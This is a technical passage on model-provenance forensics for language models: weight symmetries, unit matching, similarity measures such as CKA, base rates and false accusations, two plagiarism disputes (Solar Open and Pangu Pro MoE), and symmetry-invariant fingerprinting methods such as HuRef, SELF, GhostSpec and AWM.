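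The theory also predicts that Bayesian learning with *n* training examples favours regions of weight space with lower values of, approximately, *nL* + λ log *n*. Among regions with equal loss, it therefore favours the most degenerate. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, but Lau and colleagues found a similar tendency when they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy.

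Lau and colleagues prove that λ survives any smooth, invertible change of variables, so a thief cannot alter it with parameter symmetries. λ would still be a poor fingerprint, because it depends on the data and is a single number that unrelated models could share. Their practical estimator also penalises distance from *w*\* in the raw weights. Rescaling units changes those distances, so two equivalent copies could receive different estimates.

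### Unit matching

The hidden units of two independently trained networks are in unrelated orders, so they must be paired before the networks can be compared unit by unit. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) describes a method that runs both networks on the same inputs and records how strongly each unit responds. The similarity *S*ᵢⱼ between unit *i* of the first network and unit *j* of the second is the product of their responses to each input, summed over all inputs. The method then chooses the one-to-one pairing π that maximizes the total similarity Σᵢ *S*ᵢ,π(ᵢ).

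This is a linear assignment problem. Taking the most similar pair first can give a poor answer. Suppose unit 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the first and second units of the other network, and unit 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing unit 1 with the first unit leaves unit 2 with the second, for a total similarity of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.6. Standard algorithms find the best pairing efficiently, without trying all *h*! pairings.

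The units can also be paired by their weights, without any data. This is harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best solution for all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their method reorders one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and stops when the overall match no longer improves. The method usually takes seconds to minutes.

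Matching returns a best pairing even when two networks have nothing in common. For example, if two feed-forward layers of Llama 2 7B's size were filled with random numbers, the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units would have a cosine similarity near 0, but a unit's best match among the 11,008 units in the other layer would typically reach about 0.06. Any similarity measured after matching therefore includes some produced by the search.

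### Straight paths between independent models

Matching can also bring independent models close enough to average their weights. Mixing two models in proportion *t* gives the weights θₜ = (1 − *t*)θ_A + *t*θ_B. The loss barrier is the highest loss along this straight path minus the average loss of the two originals:

*B* = maxₜ *L*(θₜ) − ½(*L*(θ_A) + *L*(θ_B))

Two models are linearly mode connected if their barrier is close to zero. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) traces the wider idea of mode connectivity to two 2018 papers, which found low-loss paths between separately trained networks. The loss usually rises along a straight path unless one first accounts for symmetries. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and others conjectured that reordering the units is enough to linearly connect most solutions that ordinary training finds.

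*Git Re-Basin* supported the conjecture in some cases. Matching removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits and between wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. It did not remove the barrier between ResNets of normal width. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the original result needed layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation.

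The two models need not share training data. Ainsworth and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 images between two networks, so that each trained mostly on classes that were rare in the other's data. After matching, a mixture of their weights had a lower test loss than either network, although not a higher accuracy. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), independent models that are wide enough can be averaged without reordering their neurons and still perform as well as the originals.

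Reordering alone is not enough for transformers. Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream. They trained these symmetry transformations by gradient descent to reduce the loss of the mixtures, a method called learned matching. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) added the symmetries inside attention heads and trained transformations for both models at once. The table shows the resulting barriers.

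| Pair of models | Source | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-160M | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Li and Shen | 3.74 | Not reported | 0.18 |
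| Hugging Face 1.8B | Li and Shen | 7.50 | Not reported | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | Li and Shen | 8.10 | Not reported | 1.53 |

One of the two Hugging Face models was trained on educational web pages and the other on the Pile, a mixed collection. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile with its duplicate documents and the other on the Pile without them. Li and Shen do not state whether the models in each pair started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, they would not be independent.

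The low barriers between language models are also partly due to how they were measured. For Pythia-6.9B, the value–output and residual transformations alone have about 25 million adjustable parameters. Li and Shen trained them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other articles from the same collection. They report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The two original models scored 13.2 and 13.0. Mixtures with 90% of one model and 10% of the other scored 9.7 and 9.8, better than either original, while the same mixtures without matching scored worse than both. This suggests that the transformations partly adapted the mixtures to WikiText. The midpoint scored 15.7, so its loss is about 0.48 higher than that of the 90% mixtures, whereas the reported barrier is 0.18.

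The mixtures also lost much of the models' ability on other tasks. The original Pythia-1B correctly answered 83.9% of the questions in SciQ, a science test. The matched mixture scored 64.4% and the unmatched one 35.5%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.4%.

### Centred kernel alignment

Other methods compare what two networks compute internally instead of their weights. Give both networks the same *n* inputs and record one layer's responses in a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Call the matrices *X* and *Y*, and subtract each column's average. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

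CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA checks whether inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and it does not change if someone reorders the units, rotates the whole layer or multiplies all its responses by one number. It therefore needs no unit matching, and the two layers can have different widths.

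CKA can be high by chance. If two matrices of independent random numbers each have *n* rows (inputs) and *d* columns (units), their CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.8 for 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs. The chance value is different for real layers because their units' responses are correlated, but a raw CKA score means little without a chance value to compare it with.

### Do independent models converge?

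In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on the same internal representation of the world. Their evidence included comparisons between vision models' representations of pictures and language models' representations of the captions. The more capable the models were, the more similar their representations appeared. None of the vision models' weights came from the language models, so any real resemblance must have had another cause.

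Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of this trend came from how similarity was measured. Larger models have wider layers, which raises CKA by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score across all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and reran the whole calculation, including the search over layers. They then rescaled the scores so that only those higher than 95% of the shuffled results counted as similarity.

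Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. For each picture, this measure finds the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counts how many items the lists share. Chance alone gives an overlap of about 1%. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

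*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA uses numerical similarities across all the inputs, whereas the neighbour measure uses only nearby inputs and ignores distances. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers all the inputs but also ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects every input, then counts the links that the two models share. On the same 204 pairs, this measure also generally rose with model size, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those of the neighbour measure.

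You and colleagues then also required the distances to agree. At a moderately strict setting, scores on both measures fell to less than 6% of their original values. A stricter requirement was bound to lower the scores, but it also flattened their increase with model size. Both groups thus find that independent models agree much more on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are.

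*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that aligned representations may reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. The cause of the resemblance matters less to an investigator than whether it exists, because similarity from spurious correlations can also lead to a false accusation.

Some resemblance follows from behaviour alone. A model's final scores are Λγ(*x*), where γ(*x*) is its last hidden vector for the input *x* and Λ is its output matrix. Suppose a second model, with γ\* and Λ\*, gives the same scores on every input:

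Λ\*γ\*(*x*) = Λγ(*x*)

If the columns of Λ\* are linearly independent, multiplication by Λ\* can be undone, so γ\*(*x*) = *B*γ(*x*) for a fixed matrix *B*. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that *B* is unique and invertible if both models' hidden vectors have *d* entries, both output matrices have rank *d* and the first model's hidden vectors span all *d* dimensions. The proof does not depend on how the models compute those vectors or on their initial weights.

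Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of this result for models whose scores nearly agree. A student distilled from fresh random weights could therefore end up with final hidden vectors close to a linear transformation of its teacher's. CKA might still not detect this similarity, since it is invariant to rotations but not to every invertible linear transformation.

### From resemblance to common origin

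Models trained independently can be similar after matching, so similarity does not prove that one came from the other. Theus and colleagues removed the barrier between vision transformers trained from different random seeds, and Ainsworth and colleagues did the same for wide ResNets. A zero barrier after matching can therefore occur between independently trained models. High CKA is not proof either, since it can come from wide layers, shared data or similar behaviour.

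If undoing the symmetries makes nearly every weight of the suspect equal to the corresponding weight of the source, independent training is not a credible explanation. This fits the earlier finding of Zhu and colleagues that shared training data alone left no detectable link between two models' weights. A low barrier is much weaker evidence of copying, because two models can have quite different weights and still produce working mixtures.

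A low barrier without any matching is also more informative than a low barrier after matching, at least for language models of ordinary width. The unmatched barriers in Li and Shen's experiments were all above 3.7, while fine-tuned versions of one model often have much lower barriers between them. But very wide independent models can have low barriers too, and a thief can raise the barrier between a copy and its source by reordering the copy's units.

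A failed match would be inconclusive even if there were no undiscovered symmetries. The thief may have used degenerate directions that the matching method does not cover, or the method may have missed the right pairing. Ainsworth and colleagues say their own failed matches are inconclusive too, because there are far too many possible reorderings to search completely.

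## What a similarity score proves: baselines and false accusations

A high similarity score is evidence of a common origin only if unrelated models rarely score as high. In January 2026, the head of a South Korean AI company relied on a score that unrelated models can easily reach when he accused a competitor of copying a Chinese model. He apologised within days. The evidence for an accusation against Huawei in July 2025 was stronger but not conclusive.

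### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

On 30 December 2025, the South Korean start-up Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, a language model with 100 billion weights. It was Upstage's entry in a government programme to build Korean models from scratch. Five teams were competing, and the first evaluation, in January, would eliminate one. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry's criteria for originality included random starting weights and a complete training record, so a derived model would not qualify.

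On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, the learned gains in their normalisation steps. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similarity of 96.8% "in certain sections". Sionic AI's revised analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives the original figure as a cosine similarity of 0.99. The two figures may come from different layers or different averages, but Ko's first report is no longer online to check. Neither figure is unusual for LayerNorm weights.

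Gains usually start at 1, and Sionic AI notes that in many language models they remain mostly positive and close together after training. Their cosine similarity is then high whether or not the models are related. Take two lists of four gains:

*a* = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)

*b* = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

Multiplying *a* and *b* entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.21 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 4.00. Each list has a squared length of 4.04, so their cosine similarity is 4.00/4.04 = 0.990. Yet a gain that is high in *a* is no more likely to be high in *b* than a gain that is low in *a*.

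The Pearson correlation shows this because it subtracts each list's average before calculating the cosine. Both averages are 1, which leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The products of matching entries add up to 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0, so the correlation is 0.

If two lists have the same average *m*, the same standard deviation *s* (a measure of spread) and a correlation of *r*, their cosine similarity is

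(*m*² + *rs*²) / (*m*² + *s*²)

With *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, uncorrelated lists score 0.990 and identical lists score 1. Uncorrelated lists would score 0.968 if *s* were about 18% of *m*. Unrelated models with moderately varied gains could therefore produce both reported figures.

Upstage responded on 2 January in a livestreamed session in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which are evidence that does not depend on similarity. He also argued that cosine similarity was the wrong measure. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Upstage repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation and found that Solar Open's pattern did not match those of other models.

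Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. According to Digital Today, he said the gains made up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open, and that this showed the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. But the size of the part Ko examined doesn't show whether the rest differs. KoreaTechDesk reported the figure differently, as the share of Solar Open's weights that matched GLM's. Even a small share can be strong evidence. If the roughly 400,000 gains had matched to the last digit, copying would have been the obvious explanation.

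Kim also pointed to the models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Solar Open's has 196,000 tokens, GLM's has about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. The shared tokens make up 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, which is the figure Kim gave, and 53% of GLM's. Kim said that tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. But a separate tokenizer does not prove separate weights, because a developer can give an existing model a new tokenizer and continue training it, as Zhang (2025) did with a small Qwen model in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*.

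Ko apologised on 2 January, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, or on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily. He accepted that the similarity of these values was not enough to show that the models shared weights. In its revised analysis, Sionic AI also acknowledges that a cosine similarity of 0.99 can be judged only by comparing it with the scores of other pairs of models.

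In another post, Ko said that the two models' token embeddings had almost the same distribution. He attributed this to nearly identical designs and training code, and alleged that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code without credit. Upstage replied that it could not have done so because major developers do not publish their training code. Whoever is right about the code, Ko's explanation implies that similar training can produce similar statistics without shared weights. That possibility is central to the dispute over Huawei's model.

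### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Its blocks contain many parallel feed-forward layers, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Within days of the release, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model without experts. In upcycling, a developer copies a model's feed-forward layers into several experts and continues training.

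*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares how widely the attention weights are spread in each layer of two models. For each layer, the test calculates the standard deviation of the entries in the query, key, value and output matrices separately. This gives each model four sequences, with one number per layer, and the test calculates the correlation between the two models' corresponding sequences. If one model has fewer layers, the test stretches its sequences by interpolation. Yoon and colleagues chose attention matrices over normalisation gains because gains are easy to alter.

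For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. The paper also gave scores for other pairs of models, unlike Ko's first post as the press reported it. Most correlations among twelve models were between 0.3 and 0.7. Known derived models had curves close to those of their sources, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar patterns.

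Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend hardware and followed the relevant standards when using open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reported that Huawei also denied having continued the training of another company's model. It added that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained.

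The correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret, since sequences can correlate merely because both tend to rise or fall with depth. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 9, 16) follow different rules but have a correlation of 0.98. This may be why most pairs in the paper score well above zero. Shared trends also make the usual p-value misleading, because its null hypothesis is that the true correlation is zero. For two 48-layer models, a correlation of 0.5 would give a p-value of about 0.0003, although 0.5 is in the middle of the paper's ordinary range. Anyone who relied on that p-value would conclude that most language models are related.

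Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attributed to natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If some of those high-scoring pairs had separate starting weights, then similar training can produce a correlation close to 0.927 without copying.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested this by comparing independent pairs with pairs from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which share a design and training process but differ in size. The scores from Yoon and colleagues' method overlapped substantially between the two groups. Chen and colleagues' own score takes the square root of the sum of squared entries in each matrix, then correlates these values across layers. It is higher for pairs from the same series. When a matrix's entries average about zero, this square root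 is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so it is nearly the same quantity that HonestAGI measured. The spread of a model's weights therefore seems to depend partly on how developers train it and partly on its starting weights. But that would not fully explain the Pangu result, since Huawei and Alibaba are separate companies and would have needed unusually similar training recipes.

A thief could also defeat the method by doubling the value matrix in some layers and halving the output matrix in the same layers. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but alters both sequences, so a low score would not have cleared Huawei.

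Zeng and colleagues later tested the method on 60 derived pairs and 90 unrelated ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 75% of the derived models, including eight of the ten upcycled ones. Zhang included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models but classed its origin as unclear. The correlation justified a closer look at the model, but it does not prove that Huawei used Qwen's weights.

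### Comparison with unrelated models

The same similarity score can mean different things under different methods. Zeng and colleagues scored the same 90 unrelated pairs with HuRef, REEF, and their own method, AWM. REEF applies CKA to the models' internal responses. All three give identical models a score of 100.

| Method | Average, 7B models | Highest, 7B models | Average, 13B models | Highest, 13B models |
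|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 42.5 | 95.3 | 47.4 | 96.2 |
| HuRef | 3.6 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| AWM | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A score of 90 from REEF would be weak evidence of copying, while a score of 20 from HuRef would be well above the score of every unrelated pair. Zeng and colleagues therefore also measured how far the scores of derived pairs were from the average score of unrelated pairs, in standard deviations of the unrelated scores. The distance averaged 1.3 for REEF, 1.4 for the method used against Pangu and 303 for AWM.

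The unrelated pairs also need to resemble the accused pair. REEF gives Llama 2 13B a score of 15.4 with the unrelated model Plamo but 96.2 with OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the first Llama model. An investigator whose baseline contained only pairs like Llama 2 and Plamo would wrongly accuse the developers of OpenLLaMA. A fair baseline for Pangu would include independent models similar to Qwen2.5-14B in design, size and training recipe. Such models can be hard to find because developers do not always disclose whether they started from another model's weights. Zhang, for example, could not tell from Alibaba's technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B began with the weights of Qwen2-7B.

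Some methods build the baseline into the test. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes *Model Provenance Testing* as comparing a suspect model's score with those of control models known to be unrelated.

A clear difference between groups may not settle an individual case. Wu and colleagues found that models in the same lineage group had more similar token preferences than models in different groups. The p-value was below 0.0001, but that is evidence only that the groups differ on average. The AUC was 0.859, so a randomly chosen pair from different groups would score higher than a randomly chosen pair from the same group about 14% of the time.

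### Base rates

The share of accusations that are correct also depends on how common derived models are among those tested. Suppose an investigator screens 1,000 independent models and 10 derived ones for a link to one source, with a test that has a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 90% of derived models:

| | Models tested | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
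| Derived | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The test flags 19 models, of which 10 are independent and 9 are derived. A flagged model is therefore slightly more likely to be independent than derived, even though the test classifies 99% of all the models correctly. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag one independent model and nine derived ones.

A match is more likely to be correct when there was already good reason to suspect the model. If half of all suspects were derived, about 99% of the matches from the same test would be correct. But the reason for suspicion must be separate from the test. An investigator who suspects a model because its weights look similar, then cites that similarity as confirmation, counts the same evidence twice.

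Searching many possible sources also makes a false match more likely. If an investigator compares an innocent model with 100 possible sources, and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Trying many layers or several measures and reporting only the highest score has a similar effect.

A second test can remove many false matches. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag on average 0.1 of the 10 innocent models and 8.1 of the 9 derived ones. If both tests respond to a shared training recipe, their errors would not be independent, so agreement between them would add less evidence.

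### The rule of three

Base-rate calculations need a reliable false-positive rate, and a test that has made no errors so far does not necessarily have a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n*·log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error.

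AWM separated all 90 unrelated pairs from the 60 derived ones. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 3/90, or 3.3%, and on its rate of missed derived models at 3/60, or 5%. At a false-positive rate of 3.3%, screening 1,000 independent models would wrongly flag about 33 of them. Lowering the false-positive limit to 1% would take about 300 unrelated pairs without an error, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000.

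These limits assume independent trials, but the 90 pairs come from only 20 models, each of which appears in nine pairs. One model with unusual weights could affect all nine of its scores. Twenty models make only ten pairs if no model is used twice, and ten trials without an error give an exact upper limit of 26%.

AWM's real false-positive rate may be far lower than any of these limits, because its highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5 and most derived pairs scored far above that. The rule of three doesn't account for this gap because it uses only the number of errors, not the scores. To claim a much lower rate from the gap, we would have to assume how often unrelated models produce extreme scores, and 90 pairs of mostly dissimilar models provide little evidence for such an assumption.

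## Comparing weights by quantities that symmetries leave unchanged

If a thief reorders or rotates a stolen model's weights, comparing them directly with the original's no longer works. An investigator who can read both models' weights can instead compare quantities that no parameter symmetry can change, or work out what the thief did, undo it, and then compare the weights. Other methods run both models on the same text and compare their internal activations, which helps when the models have different shapes.

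### Matrix products

HuRef (Boyi Zeng and others, 2024) offers two measures. The first, PCS, is the cosine similarity between all the weights of one model and all the weights of the other. It relies on the observation that a model's weights, taken as one long vector, hardly change direction in later training. Symmetries defeat it easily. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reordering the feed-forward units, attention matrices and residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the PCS between the model and its copy to 0.04.

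The second measure, ICS, multiplies matrices together so that the thief's changes cancel. For two tokens with embeddings *e* and *e*′, one of its terms is

*e*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Ke*′

Suppose a thief rotates the residual stream by *T* and changes the coordinates inside the heads by *M*. The embeddings become *Te* and *Te*′, the query matrix becomes *MQT*ᵀ, and the key matrix becomes (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*KT*ᵀ. The term is now

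*e*ᵀ(*T*ᵀ*T*)*Q*ᵀ(*M*ᵀ(*M*⁻¹)ᵀ)*K*(*T*ᵀ*T*)*e*′

Each pair of brackets contains a change multiplied by its inverse, so all three pairs cancel, leaving the original term. Rotary encoding restricts *M* to rotating and rescaling coordinate pairs, and these changes also cancel. ICS uses similar products for the value and output matrices and for the feed-forward layers. In the reordering test, ICS stayed at 1.0000.

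Long further training does change these products. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 7B on 500 billion more tokens, and Tang and colleagues measured an ICS of only 0.018 between the two models. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports an ICS of 0.255 for the same pair, and a PCS of 0.01 where Tang and colleagues found 0.53. The groups may have lined up the matrices differently, so a score from one group's code cannot be judged against a baseline from the other's.

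ICS also depends on which tokens the investigator chooses, and a dishonest accuser could exploit that. Zhang and colleagues searched for input tokens that would make two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B, look alike, and raised the similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. A fair test would have to fix the tokens before anyone compares the models, or use no tokens.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

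A matrix turns a sphere of input vectors into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Rotating the vectors before or after the multiplication can turn the ellipsoid but does not change the lengths of its axes. The singular values therefore give a fingerprint that needs no tokens. The thief's changes above turn the product *S* = *Q*ᵀ*K* into *TST*ᵀ, which has the same singular values.

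For example, let *S* have rows (3, 0) and (0, −1). Rotating its coordinates by 45 degrees gives a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The cosine similarity between the two matrices is only 0.2, but both have singular values 3 and 1.

Comparing only singular values discards some information about the matrix. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) also has the singular values 3 and 1, although it computes different attention scores. A match in one small matrix would therefore be weak evidence of copying, and a convincing match would need to cover hundreds of values in many layers.

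GhostSpec, a method described in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), calculates the singular values of *Q*ᵀ*K* and *OV* in every layer. It keeps the largest ones, because earlier research found that fine-tuning mainly affects directions with small singular values. It then rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between two models. In a preliminary check on the four attention matrices separately, this average was 0.0002 between Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned versions, and 0.0183 between Llama 2 7B and unrelated models.

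If the suspect has lost or gained layers, GhostSpec pairs the layers in order, minimizing the total mismatch plus a penalty for every layer it skips. If someone deleted layer 10, for instance, the suspect's layer 10 should pair with the source's layer 11, with one penalty for skipping the source's layer 10. Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are truly related with the share of related pairs that the method flags. GhostSpec's F1 was 0.987, compared with 0.961 for REEF and 0.901 for PCS. Each score uses the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test pairs, so performance on new pairs could be lower.

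Zhang and colleagues' method, also called SELF, uses only the first eight layers. It combines the singular values of *Q*ᵀ*K* with the eigenvalues of *QK*ᵀ. An eigenvalue λ of a matrix *N* is a number for which some nonzero vector *v* satisfies *Nv* = λ*v*. The thief's changes turn *N* = *QK*ᵀ into *MNM*⁻¹, because the two rotations of the residual stream meet in the middle and cancel. Then

(*MNM*⁻¹)(*Mv*) = *MNv* = λ(*Mv*)

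so λ is still an eigenvalue. Eigenvalues also recover some of the lost information. The nonzero eigenvalues of *QK*ᵀ are the same as those of *Q*ᵀ*K*, and in the example they are 3 and −1, whereas the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has 3 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove their result for reorderings of the residual stream, but the algebra holds for any rotation. However, a thief can move the RMSNorm gains into *Q* and *K*, which changes their products without changing the model's outputs. An investigator can remove this difference by moving the gains into *Q* and *K* in both models before comparing them.

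SELF gives a distance, so lower values mean greater similarity. Related pairs scored up to 23.3 and unrelated pairs at least 34.5. The score of 23.3 came from a version of Llama 2 7B pruned to 1.3 billion weights. On LeaFBench, a public benchmark, SELF classified 99.6% of pairs correctly with a threshold of 24. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold partly because it gave the highest accuracy on LeaFBench, so 99.6% is probably a slight overestimate.

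The SELF paper also reports distances below 5 between DeepSeek's distilled models and the Qwen and Llama models they are based on. Because the distilled models' weights are derived from those base models, the result is not evidence that SELF can detect distillation.

### Matching the coordinates first

AWM, Zeng and colleagues' method, undoes the thief's changes to the residual stream before comparing attention weights. It starts with the embedding matrices, whose rows belong to known tokens, and keeps only the rows for tokens that both models share. Each column then lists one residual coordinate's values for the same tokens in the same order.

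Suppose the models share three tokens and have two residual coordinates. The source's columns are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and the suspect's are (0, −1, −3) and (1, 2, 0). AWM calculates the cosine similarity between every source column and every suspect column, ignores the signs, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It pairs the first source column with the second suspect column and the second with the first, for a total of 2, compared with 0.57 for the other pairing. The second source column and the first suspect column have a cosine similarity of −1, so the thief also flipped the sign of one coordinate.

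AWM applies the same reordering and sign flips to the query and key matrices. The thief may also have rotated coordinate pairs inside the heads, as rotary encoding allows. AWM compares the matrices with CKA, a similarity measure that these rotations do not change, so it does not need to recover them. It then averages the absolute values of the results over all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, it first finds the best pairing of layers. The whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

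For this step, AWM uses an unbiased version of CKA, because ordinary CKA gives a score of about 0.5 to two random matrices the size of Llama 2 7B's query matrices. Most of this chance similarity arises because the formula compares each coordinate with itself. The unbiased version leaves out those comparisons and corrects for the remaining chance similarity, so random matrices average about zero. Fine-tuned models scored 356 standard deviations above the average for unrelated models with the unbiased version, compared with 18 with ordinary CKA.

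Zeng and colleagues tested 60 derived models, ten for each of six kinds of change. The table shows how many each method detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Change to the source model | AWM | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long further training | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Upcycling | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Adding images, video or audio | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 6 |
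| Pruning | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Against the 90 unrelated pairs, the AUC was 1.000 for AWM, 0.957 for HuRef and 0.778 for REEF. The model with the most further training was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. Its HuRef score was only 0.6 standard deviations from the unrelated average, which made it look like an unrelated model, while its AWM score was 135 standard deviations away.

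The related pair that AWM separated least clearly from unrelated pairs was a one-billion-weight Llama model and the eight-billion-weight model it was pruned from, at a distance of 12 standard deviations. The published figures imply a score of about 4 out of 100 for this pair, while the highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5. A heavily pruned model can therefore be much closer to the unrelated range than AWM's average distance of 303 standard deviations suggests.

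The rule of three's 3.3% upper limit on AWM's false-positive rate still applies, and there is less evidence on how often AWM misses models altered in any one way. For example, detecting all ten pruned models tested is compatible with missing up to 26% of pruned models in general.

### Attaching a probability to a match

A similarity score needs a baseline of unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, avoid this by calculating how likely a match would be by chance. Their method, MDIR, also starts with the embeddings of shared tokens. Let *E* and *E*′ be the two embedding matrices, with one row per token and *n* columns. MDIR finds the rotation or reflection *U* that makes *EU*ᵀ as close as possible to *E*′, and then the reordering *P* that is most like *U*. It measures their agreement by

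*c* = Tr(*PU*ᵀ)

which is the sum of the entries of *U* in the *n* positions that *P* selects. If the suspect is a reordered copy, *U* equals *P* and *c* equals *n*.

The null hypothesis is that the models are unrelated and *U* is equally likely to be any rotation or reflection. For a reordering chosen in advance, *c* would then be close to zero, and the chance of reaching a value *c* or higher would be roughly exp(−*c*²/2) at most. But MDIR picks the best of *n*! reorderings, so it multiplies this chance by *n*!:

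*p* ≤ *n*! · exp(−*c*²/2)

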